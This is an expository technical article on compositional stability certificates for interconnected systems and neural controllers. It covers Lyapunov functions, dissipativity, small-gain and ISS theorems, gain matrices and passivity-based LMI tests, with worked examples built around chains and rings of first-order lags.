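# Small-gain, passivity and dissipativity certificates for interconnected neural controllers

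## What a compositional stability certificate is

A compositional stability certificate is a proof that a system of connected parts is stable, based on properties that each part has on its own. The idea grew out of circuit theory and control theory, and engineers now apply it to power grids, models of chemical reactions in cells, and machines controlled by trained neural networks. They do not need a model of the whole system, but they do need a reliable statement about each part. That can be hard to get for an opaque subsystem, meaning one whose internal model is not available to whoever has to certify the whole. A neural network controller trained by trial and error can be opaque, and so can another company's product.

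### Feedback, stability and neural controllers

Two subsystems are in feedback when each one's output is the other's input, and each is called the other's counterpart. For example, a heating controller reads the room temperature and sets the heat, which changes the temperature it reads next. In negative feedback, the loop reverses the signal's sign once, so a deviation leads to a correction in the opposite direction. An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in unless disturbed. It is stable if a small disturbance moves the system only a small distance away, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to the equilibrium.

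A neural controller is a trained network that maps measurements to actions. It multiplies its inputs by trained weights, passes the results through simple fixed curves (activation functions) and usually repeats this over several layers. In a static controller, each action depends only on the current measurement. A controller with memory also carries an internal state from one moment to the next, which helps when the measurements do not include everything about the machine being controlled (the "plant"). Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, represent both types with one model, a linear system joined to a block of activation functions. They want a proof because controllers from standard reinforcement learning are sensitive to their inputs and may behave unexpectedly.

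The boundaries between subsystems are partly a matter of choice. An engineer can treat the neural network and the plant it controls as two separate subsystems, or treat them together as one subsystem connected to the rest of a grid or factory.

### Two stable subsystems that form an unstable loop

The simplest subsystem with memory is a lag. Its output $x$ follows its input $u$ with some delay, according to

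$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + k_1 u .$$

With no input, the output decays to zero, and with a constant input it settles at $k_1$ times that input. Engineers abbreviate this equation as the transfer function $k_1/(s+1)$, where $s$ stands for the time derivative, so $(s+1)x = k_1u$ is the same equation. A squared denominator, as in $k_2/(s+1)^2$, means the signal passes through two such lags in a row, with an overall steady-state amplification of $k_2$.

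The single lag $k_1/(s+1)$ and the double lag $k_2/(s+1)^2$ are each stable by themselves for any values of $k_1$ and $k_2$. When they are connected in negative feedback, the loop is stable only while the product $k_1k_2$ is below 8.

Following a sine wave round the loop shows why the threshold is 8. At a frequency of $\sqrt{3}$ radians per unit of time, each lag halves the wave's amplitude (apart from the factors $k_1$ and $k_2$) and delays it by a sixth of a cycle. After three lags, the wave is half a cycle late and an eighth of its original size. The sign reversal shifts it by another half cycle, so it returns in step with itself, multiplied by $k_1k_2/8$, and is larger than when it started if $k_1k_2$ exceeds 8. The same threshold follows from the algebra. The motions of the loop grow or decay like $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves $(s+1)^3 = -k_1k_2$. The largest real part among the solutions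 is $\tfrac12(k_1k_2)^{1/3}-1$, which is positive exactly when $k_1k_2$ exceeds 8.

With $k_1=k_2=3$ the product is 9, and the loop oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 15 per cent per cycle. With $k_1=k_2=2$ the product is 4, and the oscillation shrinks to about 39 per cent of its previous size each cycle, so the loop settles.

The limit of 8 is one case of the secant condition, a classical result for loops of $n$ first-order lags under negative feedback. Sontag's *A notion of passivity gain and a generalization of the "secant condition"* gives the bound on the product of their amplifications as $(\sec(\pi/n))^n$. The bound is 8 for three lags and 4 for four, and it falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. It is exact when all the lags are equal, as they are here.

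Suppose different companies own the two subsystems, and $k_2$ is 3. If the owner of the single lag raises $k_1$ from 2 to 3, the product goes from 6 to 9 and the loop becomes unstable, even though the single lag is still stable by itself. A certificate therefore can't rely only on each part being stable by itself. The local statement for each part has to describe how it responds to any input from the other.

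### From Lyapunov functions to the port

The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, which Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in his 1892 doctoral dissertation. It is a function $V(x)$ of the state, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, that never increases along any trajectory. *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 2007) explains that this can be checked without solving the differential equation. For a system $dx/dt=f(x)$, it is enough that $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)$ is nowhere positive. Proving that the state returns to the equilibrium requires a stronger condition, for instance that this expression is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

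A Lyapunov function is defined for a closed system, one that runs on its own. A subsystem is open because another subsystem acts on it. The two interact through a port, which is the pair of the subsystem's input and output signals. Willems gives the example of a circuit with two terminals, one capacitor, one inductor and two resistors. The voltage $v$ and current $i$ at the terminals form the port, and their product is the power that flows in. The stored energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}CV_C^2$ in the capacitor plus $\tfrac{1}{2}LI_L^2$ in the inductor, changes at the rate $v\,i$ minus the rate at which the resistors give off heat. This energy can increase, so it is not a Lyapunov function, but it never increases faster than the terminals supply energy. If the terminals are short-circuited, the voltage is zero, no power flows in, and the stored energy becomes an ordinary Lyapunov function for the closed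 circuit.

### Dissipativity, with gain and passivity as two cases

Willems' concept of dissipativity keeps this bookkeeping and drops the requirement that the quantity be physical energy. It needs a supply rate $w(u,y)$, which is a function of the input and output at the port, and a storage function $V(x)\ge 0$, which measures what the subsystem holds. The subsystem is dissipative with respect to $w$ if

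$$V(x(T)) - V(x(0)) \;\le\; \int_0^T w\big(u(t),y(t)\big)\,dt$$

for every starting state, every permitted input and every duration $T$. In words, the subsystem never stores more than the supply rate has delivered. When $V$ is differentiable, the inequality amounts to $dV/dt\le w(u,y)$ at every moment.

Two supply rates do most of the work. A subsystem is passive if it is dissipative with respect to $w=u\cdot y$, the general form of voltage times current, so that it cannot generate energy at its port. The other supply rate is $w=\gamma^2|u|^2-|y|^2$. Putting it into the inequality and using $V(x(T))\ge 0$ gives

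$$\int_0^T |y|^2\,dt \;\le\; \gamma^2\int_0^T |u|^2\,dt + V(x(0)) .$$

The energy of the output signal (the integral of its square) is at most $\gamma^2$ times that of the input signal, plus the energy initially stored in the subsystem. The smallest $\gamma$ for which this bound holds is the $L_2$ gain. These are the definitions in van der Schaft's *Dissipative Systems Theory* (2017), up to a factor of one half in the supply rate for gain.

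The single lag from the running example, with output $y=x$ and positive $k_1$, satisfies both versions, and a line of algebra proves each.

| Supply rate | Property | Storage function for $k_1/(s+1)$ | Why the inequality holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$, with no input | stability | $x^2$ | $dV/dt=-2x^2$ |
| $\gamma^2u^2-y^2$ with $\gamma=k_1$ | $L_2$ gain at most $k_1$ | $x^2$ | $dV/dt=k_1^2u^2-y^2-(x-k_1u)^2$ |
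| $u\,y$ | passivity | $x^2/(2k_1)$ | $dV/dt=u\,y-x^2/k_1$ |

The zero-supply row is the Lyapunov condition again. The same rule applies to controllers that act in discrete steps, with the difference $V(x(t+1))-V(x(t))$ in place of the derivative. For the discrete case, *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) writes the supply rate as a single matrix, where one choice of entries gives passivity and another gives a gain bound.

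The double lag has a finite gain, $k_2$, but it is not passive. At the frequency $\sqrt3$ its output runs a third of a cycle behind its input, so the integral of $u\cdot y$ over each cycle is negative, and the subsystem returns supply to its counterpart without limit as the cycles repeat. In van der Schaft's terms, the available storage is the most supply that any input can extract from the subsystem, starting from a given state. He proves that the subsystem is dissipative if and only if the available storage is finite for every starting state. If the subsystem can reach all its states from one particular state, checking that state is enough.

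This theorem is important for opaque subsystems because it expresses dissipativity in terms of signals at the port. A storage function must exist, but nobody needs to disclose it or even know it. It is usually not unique, and any weighted average of two storage functions is also a storage function. The condition is hard to check in practice because it must hold for every input over every duration, and no experiment can try them all.

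The ideas behind both supply rates predate the common framework. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, Zames (1966) sought to assess feedback loops from broad features of their input-output behaviour, related to amplification and delay, without assuming that the parts were linear or time-invariant. The small-gain and passivity theorems originate in his results on loops with gain below one and on pairs of "positive" parts. Willems introduced storage functions and supply rates in two 1972 papers. According to Hughes and Branford (2021), in *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis*, those papers unified earlier work on electrical networks, optimal control and the stability of interconnected systems, and established dissipativity as a concept of its own.

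### Why one certificate for the whole is often out of reach

An engineer could in principle search for one Lyapunov function for the whole interconnection, but the first obstacle is size. A quadratic function of $n$ states has $n(n+1)/2$ coefficients. For a hypothetical grid of 100 devices with 20 states each, a single Lyapunov function would have about two million coefficients, while 100 separate storage functions, one per device, would have 21,000 in total.

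Divided ownership can prevent anyone from building a full central model, even where computing power would allow it. Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026) write in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* that such a model is intractable for grids full of converters, the electronic devices that connect solar plants, batteries and data centres to the network. It also does not exist, because operators and vendors keep their data separate. After an instability, operators put considerable effort into tuning simulation models to reproduce the event, but they remain largely unable to predict the next one. A single model of the whole grid also hides which interaction caused the instability.

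When a device joins, leaves or receives new control software, a Lyapunov function for the old interconnection does not prove that the new one is stable. With a separate certificate for each device, the owner of the changed device proves its property again, and someone repeats the check on the interconnection.

### Local property, wiring and composition condition

The general scheme starts from a local certificate for each subsystem: a proof, made without a model of the rest, that subsystem $i$ is dissipative with respect to a stated supply rate $w_i(u_i,y_i)$. Then comes the wiring, which for linear connections is a matrix $M$ that says which outputs feed which inputs, $u=My$. The composition condition asks for positive weights $p_1,\dots,p_N$ such that

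$$\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,w_i(u_i,y_i)\;\le\;0 \qquad\text{for all } y, \text{ with } u=My .$$

If such weights exist, adding the weighted local inequalities shows that $V=\sum_i p_iV_i$ never increases. $V$ is then a Lyapunov function for the whole system, provided that each storage function is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. For quadratic supply rates, the condition is a matrix inequality whose size depends on the number of port signals, not on the number of internal states. Once certified, a neural controller with ten thousand internal states is therefore no harder to compose than a single lag with the same number of port signals.

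*Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM* (2014) treats the search for suitable supply rates as a feasibility problem, with separate constraints for each subsystem and global constraints for their interconnection. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) uses the same structure, where weighted local properties and a matrix inequality on the network together imply that the grid is stable.

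The simplest case has two passive subsystems in negative feedback, $u_1=-y_2$ and $u_2=y_1$. Their supplies $u_1y_1$ and $u_2y_2$ cancel, so the condition holds with both weights equal to one. Hughes and Branford describe Willems' general version, in which the wiring is neutral, meaning that it neither adds nor absorbs supply, as with Kirchhoff's laws in a circuit. They also note that the interconnection must be well-posed, meaning that the connected equations have a solution, and that this can fail for electric circuits. Proving that the system returns to equilibrium requires some of the inequalities to be strict, because it is not enough that the weighted sum of storage functions never increases.

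A composition condition is sufficient but usually not necessary. In the running example with $k_1=k_2=2$, the loop settles, but neither the cancellation argument nor the small-gain theorem can prove it. The cancellation argument fails because the double lag is not passive, and the small-gain theorem requires the product of the gains to be below 1, whereas here it is 4. Sontag's theorem reaches the true limit of 8 from local properties, but it treats the loop as three single lags, each with its own passivity property, so the owner of the double lag would have to reveal its internal structure.

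## Small-gain conditions for pairs and networks

The small-gain theorem uses one number from each subsystem, its $L_2$ gain, which makes it the easiest composition condition to apply.

### One trip round the loop

Let $\|u\|$ be the square root of a signal's energy up to some time $T$. The bound that defines the gain then implies $\|y_1\|\le\gamma_1\|u_1\|+b_1$, where $b_1$ depends only on what subsystem 1 stores at the start, and the same holds for subsystem 2. Suppose that outside disturbances $d_1$ and $d_2$ also enter, so that $u_1=d_1-y_2$ and $u_2=d_2+y_1$. Following the signal from the input of subsystem 1 back to itself gives

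$$\|u_1\|\le\|d_1\|+\|y_2\|\le\|d_1\|+b_2+\gamma_2\|u_2\|\le\|d_1\|+b_2+\gamma_2\big(\|d_2\|+b_1+\gamma_1\|u_1\|\big),$$

and moving the last term to the left gives

$$(1-\gamma_1\gamma_2)\,\|u_1\|\le\|d_1\|+b_2+\gamma_2\big(\|d_2\|+b_1\big).$$

If $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$, dividing by the bracket gives a bound on $\|u_1\|$ that does not depend on $T$. Disturbances of finite energy therefore produce signals of finite energy, however long the loop runs. If the product is 1 or more, the inequality does not bound $\|u_1\|$.

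The general composition condition gives the same threshold. With the supply rates $\gamma_i^2u_i^2-y_i^2$, the weights must satisfy $p_2\gamma_2^2\le p_1\le p_2/\gamma_1^2$, and such weights exist only if $\gamma_1\gamma_2\le1$.

In the running example the gains are $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the theorem certifies the loop only for $k_1k_2<1$, an eighth of the true limit. Both subsystems amplify constant signals most, but the sign reversal turns a constant deviation into a correction, and the loop multiplies the oscillation that returns in phase by only $k_1k_2/8$. A gain contains no information about timing or sign. Without the sign reversal the two gains would be the same, but the loop would obey $(s+1)^3=k_1k_2$ and grow as soon as $k_1k_2$ exceeded 1, so a test based only on the gains has to reject both loops when $k_1k_2>1$.

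### Gains that depend on the size of the signal

For many nonlinear subsystems no single number will do. If a subsystem's output settles at the square of a constant input, it shrinks 0.1 to 0.01 and amplifies 10 to 100, so its gain is infinite. Input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, replaces the number with a function. A system $dx/dt=f(x,u)$ is ISS if

$$|x(t)|\;\le\;\beta\big(|x(0)|,t\big)+\gamma\big(\sup|u|\big)$$

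for every starting state, every bounded input and every $t\ge0$. The function $\beta$ increases with the size of the starting state and fades to zero over time. The gain $\gamma$ is a continuous increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. The effect of the start therefore dies out, and the state ends up within a bound set by the largest value of the input. For the single lag, $\beta=e^{-t}|x(0)|$ and $\gamma(r)=k_1r$ will do.

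Engineers usually prove ISS with an ISS-Lyapunov function. This is a function $V(x)$, zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and growing without limit as $|x|$ grows, for which

$$V(x)\ge\gamma(|u|)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u)\le-\alpha(|x|),$$

where $\alpha$ is positive except at zero. In words, $V$ falls whenever the state is large compared with the input. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009), in *Small gain theorems for large scale systems and construction of ISS Lyapunov functions*, show that a system is ISS exactly when it has such a function, and that the function may have kinks. The $\gamma$ here generally differs from the one in the definition of ISS. Their example is a system with two inputs,

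$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x-2x^3+\tfrac12(1+2x^2)u^2+\tfrac12w .$$

With $V=x^2/2$, the derivative $dV/dt$ is at most $-x^4$ whenever $V$ is at least as large as both $u^4/2$ and $w^2/2$. These two terms are the gain functions for the inputs $u$ and $w$, and only the larger one determines how large $V$ must be.

For a pair of ISS subsystems, let $\gamma_{12}$ be the gain from subsystem 2 to subsystem 1, so that $V_1$ falls whenever $V_1\ge\gamma_{12}(V_2)$, and let $\gamma_{21}$ be the gain in the other direction. The nonlinear small-gain condition is

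$$\gamma_{12}\big(\gamma_{21}(r)\big)<r\qquad\text{for every } r>0 .$$

The composition of the two gains must be less than $r$ for every $r>0$, though either gain alone may exceed $r$ for some values. For example, $\gamma_{21}(r)=r^2$ and $\gamma_{12}(r)=\tfrac12\sqrt r$ satisfy this condition because $\gamma_{12}(\gamma_{21}(r))=r/2$. The linear small-gain theorem does not apply to this pair, because no straight line through zero bounds $\gamma_{21}$ for large $r$ or $\gamma_{12}$ for small $r$.

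Jiang, Teel and Praly proved the first theorem of this kind in 1994. Jiang, Mareels and Wang (1995), in *A Lyapunov formulation of nonlinear small gain theorem for interconnected systems*, then built an ISS-Lyapunov function for the pair from the two local ones. Dashkovskiy and colleagues explain the construction. The condition leaves a gap between $\gamma_{21}$ and the inverse of $\gamma_{12}$, which in the example are $r^2$ and $4r^2$. Any suitable increasing function $\sigma_2$ in the gap, say $2r^2$, makes

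$$V=\max\{V_1,\;\sigma_2^{-1}(V_2)\}=\max\{V_1,\;\sqrt{V_2/2}\}$$

a Lyapunov function for the whole. When $V_1$ is the larger entry, $V_2$ is at most $2V_1^2$, so $\gamma_{12}(V_2)$ is at most $0.71\,V_1$ and $V_1$ must fall. When the other entry is larger, the same reasoning shows that $V_2$ falls.

### Effects that add

The 1994 theorem is stricter and requires the composition to stay below $r$ even when both gains are slightly enlarged. Dashkovskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to how the effects on a subsystem combine. The extra margin is necessary in the sum form, where the effects of the starting state, the other subsystem and the outside input add up, but not in the maximum form, where only the largest effect counts.

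Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, give a counterexample that shows why:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1+x_2(1-e^{-x_2})+u,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-x_2+x_1(1-e^{-x_1})+u .$$

Each gain is $r(1-e^{-r})$, which is below $r$ for all $r > 0$, so their composition is too. But the gap between the gain and $r$ is $re^{-r}$, which tends to zero as $r$ grows. If both states start at 10, a constant input of $10e^{-10}$, about 0.00045, keeps them there forever. At 20, an input of about 0.00000004 is enough. Arbitrarily small inputs can therefore sustain arbitrarily large states, so the pair is not ISS.

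### From pairs to networks

The gains between $n$ subsystems form a gain matrix $\Gamma$, where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the gain from subsystem $j$ to subsystem $i$ and the diagonal is zero.

In the maximum form, the test is the cyclic condition, which requires the composition of the gains along every closed path that visits no subsystem twice to be below $r$ for every $r>0$. For linear gains, this means that the product of the gains along every cycle is below 1. Liu, Hill and Jiang, in *Lyapunov formulation of ISS cyclic-small-gain in continuous-time dynamical networks*, construct an ISS-Lyapunov function for any network that satisfies this condition. Ten subsystems that all affect one another form more than a million cycles, but for linear gains there is no need to list them, because a standard shortest-path algorithm applied to the negative logarithms of the gains can detect whether any cycle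 has a product above 1.

When the effects add and the gains are linear, the cycles cannot be judged separately, because several moderate ones can feed each other. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that the network is ISS if the spectral radius of $\Gamma$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The reason is the trip round the loop in matrix form. Let the vector $m$ hold the peak size of each subsystem's state, and let $d$ hold the contributions of the starting states and outside inputs. Then $m\le\Gamma m+d$, and substituting this inequality into itself again and again gives

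$$m\le(I+\Gamma+\Gamma^2+\Gamma^3+\cdots)\,d .$$

The term $\Gamma^kd$ is the contribution of $d$ after passing through $k$ links. The series converges exactly when the spectral radius of $\Gamma$ is below 1. For two subsystems, it contains the geometric series $1+\gamma_{12}\gamma_{21}+(\gamma_{12}\gamma_{21})^2+\cdots$, whose sum is the factor $1/(1-\gamma_{12}\gamma_{21})$ in the pairwise theorem.

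Nonlinear gains have no spectral radius, so Dashkovskiy and colleagues instead require that, for every non-zero list of sizes, applying the gains to the list shrinks at least one entry, again with a margin.

### A network of three subsystems

Suppose three lags affect one another according to $dx_i/dt=-x_i+\sum_j\gamma_{ij}x_j$, with

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&0.3\\0.6&0&0.2\\0.4&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

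The two-member cycles have products 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10, and the two cycles through all three subsystems have products 0.09 and 0.04. The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^3=0.52\lambda+0.13$, where 0.52 is the sum of the first three products and 0.13 is the sum of the last two. The largest eigenvalue is about 0.82, which is below 1, so the network passes the small-gain test.

Raising the effect of subsystem 1 on subsystem 2, the entry 0.6, eventually makes it fail.

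| Effect of 1 on 2 | Largest cycle product | Test if only the largest effect counts | Spectral radius | Test if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | passes | 0.82 | passes |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | passes | 0.96 | passes |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | passes | 1.10 | fails |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | fails | 1.33 | fails |

The effects add in this network, so the small-gain condition depends on the spectral radius, which limits the entry to about 1.14. In a network where only the largest effect counted, the limit would be 2.

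At 2.5 these lags really are unstable, with a motion that grows like $e^{0.33t}$. Reversing the sign of subsystem 2's effect on subsystem 1 leaves the gain matrix unchanged, so the test still fails, but every motion of the new network dies out, the slowest like $e^{-0.70t}$.

### The largest scaled function

The row with entry 1.0 shows why the local functions need scaling. For these lags each $V_i$ can be $|x_i|$. The unscaled maximum of the three can increase: when all three states equal 1, the others push $x_2$ with a strength of $1.0+0.2=1.2$, more than its own decay of 1. Now take

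$$V=\max\left\{|x_1|,\;\frac{|x_2|}{1.25},\;\frac{|x_3|}{1.1}\right\}$$

and suppose $V=1$. If the second entry is the largest, then $|x_2|=1.25$ while $|x_1|\le1$ and $|x_3|\le1.1$. The push on $x_2$ is at most $1.0+0.22=1.22$, less than its decay of 1.25, so $|x_2|$ falls. For the first entry the push is at most 0.955 against a decay of 1, and for the third 1.025 against 1.1. Whichever entry is largest is therefore falling, and so is $V$. Multiplying all the states by the same factor changes none of these comparisons, so the argument holds at every size.

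In general, Dashkovskiy and colleagues use $V=\max_iV_i/s_i$ with positive numbers $s_i$ that satisfy $s_i>\sum_j\gamma_{ij}s_j$. Such numbers exist exactly when the spectral radius of $\Gamma$ is below 1. If every subsystem affects every other, directly or through other subsystems, the entries of an eigenvector of $\Gamma$ can serve as the $s_i$.

Nonlinear gains need scaling functions $\sigma_i$ in place of the numbers. For the maximum form, *Input-to-state stability of interconnected hybrid systems* (2010) gives an explicit formula that applies the gains to a starting vector up to $n-1$ times and keeps the largest result. For other forms, Dashkovskiy and colleagues use a topological argument to prove that the functions exist, and point to a numerical algorithm for finding them.

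A maximum has kinks where two entries tie. To get a smooth function that a network could approximate, *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (Grüne, 2020) uses a different small-gain condition that yields a sum of rescaled local functions.

### Weak and strong coupling

If effects travel only one way along a chain, there are no cycles and the network passes the small-gain test however large the gains are. More generally, only groups of subsystems that affect one another in both directions need testing. Dense coupling requires small gains. If each of $n$ subsystems affects all the others with the same gain $g$ and the effects add, the spectral radius is $(n-1)g$, so a hundred devices would each have to keep $g$ below about 0.01. Rewriting the effects in the maximum form doesn't help, because bounding a sum of 99 terms by its largest term multiplies the gain by 99. If each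 device has only four neighbours, the limit is 0.25 for any number of devices. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) extends the theory to infinitely many subsystems, and for linear gains the condition is again a spectral radius below 1.

The gains also depend on which local functions the engineers choose. For example, if two identical subsystems each have two states that decay at rates 1 and 1/4, and each state is coupled to its twin with strength $\delta$, the pair is stable for $\delta<1/4$. Dashkovskiy and colleagues have a formula for computing the gains of linear subsystems from quadratic local functions. With $V_i=x_{i1}^2+4x_{i2}^2$, the formula certifies the pair only up to $\delta=1/8$, while with $V_i=x_{i1}^2+x_{i2}^2$ it certifies the pair for all $\delta<1/4$. An engineer who picks a poor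 function reports a gain that is larger than necessary, and the network may fail the small-gain condition for that reason alone.

### Who needs to know which gains

The owner of subsystem $i$ can establish row $i$ of the gain matrix without a model of the others' dynamics. But a gain between Lyapunov functions compares $V_i$ with $V_j$, so the owners must at least agree on what each function measures. Someone then has to collect the rows. In the three-subsystem example, the limit of 1.14 depends on all the other entries, so the owner of subsystem 2 can't calculate it from row 2 alone.

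*Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) trains neural networks to serve as ISS-Lyapunov functions and avoids this central step. It uses the maximum form and requires each individual gain to be below $r$, which neighbours can check between themselves and which makes every cycle contract. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) calls the same requirement "very conservative" for infinite networks.

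How much stricter the local test is than the cyclic one depends on the scaling. Liu, Jiang and Hill, in *Lyapunov-ISS cyclic-small-gain in hybrid dynamical networks*, prove that any network of their type that meets the cyclic condition can be transformed into one whose gains are all below $r$. In the third row of the table, for instance, dividing $V_2$ by 1.7 turns the gain of 1.5 into 0.88 and the two gains of 0.5 into 0.85. The local test then passes wherever the cyclic one would, but choosing 1.7 required knowing gains in three different rows. Without a coordinator, the owners must find compatible scales by negotiating or, as Zhang and colleagues do, by training the functions together.

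Grüne lists further practical obstacles: gains can be difficult to estimate, and suitable local Lyapunov functions can be even harder to construct. An opaque subsystem adds another obstacle, because $V_i$ depends on an internal state that outsiders cannot see. The $L_2$ version avoids this last problem because its gain relates only the signals at the port.

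## Passivity, dissipativity and the network test

The small-gain theorem limits how much the subsystems may amplify a signal. Passivity instead restricts the direction in which supply can flow, without limiting the size of the signals.

### The passivity theorem

Suppose two passive subsystems with storage functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ form a negative feedback loop, and disturbances enter as before, so that $u_1=d_1-y_2$ and $u_2=d_2+y_1$. Adding the two dissipation inequalities gives

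$$\frac{d}{dt}(V_1+V_2)\;\le\;u_1y_1+u_2y_2\;=\;(d_1-y_2)\,y_1+(d_2+y_1)\,y_2\;=\;d_1y_1+d_2y_2 .$$

The terms $-y_2y_1$ and $y_1y_2$ are the supply that passes between the subsystems, and they cancel. Only the supply from outside remains, so the loop is passive and can become a subsystem in a larger interconnection. Without disturbances, $V_1+V_2$ never increases, so the equilibrium is stable if both storage functions are zero there and positive elsewhere.

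The proof doesn't depend on the gains. The product $y_1y_2$ enters the two subsystems' supplies with opposite signs, so it cancels in their sum however large $y_1$ is. For example, a loop of two single lags with gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ has the characteristic equation $(s+1)^2=-k_1k_2$, with roots $-1\pm i\sqrt{k_1k_2}$. Higher gains make the loop oscillate faster, but every motion still decays like $e^{-t}$. With $k_1=k_2=1000$ the loop is stable, although the product of the gains is a million times the small-gain limit.

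### Which strictness gives finite gain or convergence

Passivity alone does not make disturbances die out. An integrator, $dx/dt=u$ with $y=x$, is passive with storage $x^2/2$. Two integrators in negative feedback exchange energy without losing any, so they oscillate forever, and a disturbance at 1 radian per unit of time makes the oscillation grow without limit.

For a finite gain, at least one subsystem has to absorb supply. Khong and van der Schaft (2018), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, distinguish two forms. Starting with nothing stored, a subsystem is output strictly passive if

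$$\int_0^T u\cdot y\,dt\;\ge\;\varepsilon\int_0^T|y|^2\,dt$$

for some $\varepsilon>0$ and all inputs and durations. It is strictly passive if the right-hand side can also include a term $\delta\int|u|^2dt$ with $\delta>0$. The single lag is output strictly passive with $\varepsilon=1/k_1$. It is not strictly passive, because that requires an output that responds to the input instantly.

If both subsystems are output strictly passive with the same $\varepsilon$, the sum above becomes $\varepsilon\|y\|^2\le\|d\|\,\|y\|$, where $y$ and $d$ each combine two signals. Dividing by $\varepsilon\|y\|$ gives $\|y\|\le\|d\|/\varepsilon$, so the gain of the loop is at most $1/\varepsilon$.

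| One subsystem | Its counterpart | What follows for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| passive | passive | total storage never increases without disturbances; the gain may be infinite |
| output strictly passive | passive | finite gain from $d_1$ to $y_1$ if $d_2=0$ |
| output strictly passive | output strictly passive | finite gain from both disturbances to both outputs |
| strictly passive | passive | finite gain from both disturbances to both outputs |

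Convergence of the state also requires detectability, which means that the state goes to zero whenever the input and output both stay at zero. Without it, an internal oscillation that doesn't appear in the output could continue even though output strictness drives the outputs to zero.

### One matrix inequality for any wiring

The same addition works for any number of subsystems and any linear wiring $u=My$. To keep the notation short, let each subsystem have one input and one output, and write its quadratic supply rate as

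$$w_i=a_iu_i^2+2b_iu_iy_i+c_iy_i^2 .$$

Passivity is the case $a_i=c_i=0$ and $b_i=\tfrac12$, and a gain bound is the case $a_i=\gamma_i^2$, $b_i=0$ and $c_i=-1$. Different subsystems can have supply rates of different types. Now multiply each supply rate by a weight $p_i>0$ and put the products $p_ia_i$, $p_ib_i$ and $p_ic_i$ on the diagonals of three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The weighted sum is

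$$\sum_ip_iw_i=u^\top Au+2u^\top By+y^\top Cy .$$

Replacing $u$ by $My$ leaves an expression in $y$ alone:

$$\sum_ip_iw_i=y^\top\big(M^\top AM+M^\top B+BM+C\big)\,y .$$

This is never positive exactly when

$$M^\top AM+M^\top B+BM+C\;\preceq\;0,$$

where $\preceq0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The weights enter the matrix linearly, which makes this a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition that standard solvers can check. Any weights that the solver finds satisfy the composition condition. If the inequality is strict, the network also has a finite gain from disturbances to outputs.

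Moylan and Hill published this kind of test in 1978, and Vidyasagar developed it in a 1981 book on large interconnected systems. *Networks of dissipative systems* (Arcak, Meissen and Packard, 2016) extends the approach from stability to performance and safety. To get a performance guarantee, such as a limit on how strongly a disturbance affects one output, the engineer adds that disturbance and output to the wiring and subtracts the desired supply rate of the whole network from the sum.

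With passive subsystems and equal weights, the LMI reduces to $M^\top+M\preceq0$. It holds with equality if the wiring is skew-symmetric, meaning that any two subsystems affect each other with equal strength and opposite signs. This is true for any number of subsystems. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) points out that the small-gain approach does not generally scale this way.

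### A ring of lags

In a ring, each subsystem feeds the next and the last feeds the first with its sign reversed. For three or more subsystems this wiring is not skew-symmetric, so passivity alone is not enough and each subsystem needs some strictness. A lag $dx/dt=-x+\gamma u$ with output $y=x$ and storage $x^2/2$ satisfies

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-y^2+\gamma\,uy .$$

Take three such lags with the same gain $r$ and equal weights. With $u_1=-y_3$, $u_2=y_1$ and $u_3=y_2$, the sum is

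$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-(y_1^2+y_2^2+y_3^2)+r\,(y_1y_2+y_2y_3-y_3y_1).$$

Since $(y_1-y_2+y_3)^2\ge0$, the second bracket is at most half the first. Therefore

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le-\Big(1-\frac r2\Big)(y_1^2+y_2^2+y_3^2),$$

and $V$ falls whenever $r<2$, which is a product of gains below 8.

Unequal gains need unequal weights. Changing the units of the signal between two lags raises one gain and lowers the next by the same factor, so an engineer can make all the gains equal without changing their product. The weights do the same job. Arcak, in *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems*, gives explicit weights for any number of lags. With $n$ of them, $\cos(\pi/n)$ takes the place of the factor one half, and he proves that suitable weights exist if and only if

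$$\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_n<\big(\sec(\pi/n)\big)^n .$$

This is the secant condition from the running example, also called the secant criterion. For two lags, the right-hand side is infinite, which agrees with the passivity theorem. For ten lags, it is about 1.65, not far above the small-gain limit of 1.

In the running example with $k_1=k_2=2$, the double lag splits into two single lags with a gain of $\sqrt2$ each. The weights then give

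$$V=\tfrac12\big(x_1^2+1.26\,x_2^2+1.59\,x_3^2\big),$$

which falls at least as fast as $e^{-0.41t}$. The state therefore shrinks at least like $e^{-0.21t}$, and this is the actual rate of the loop.

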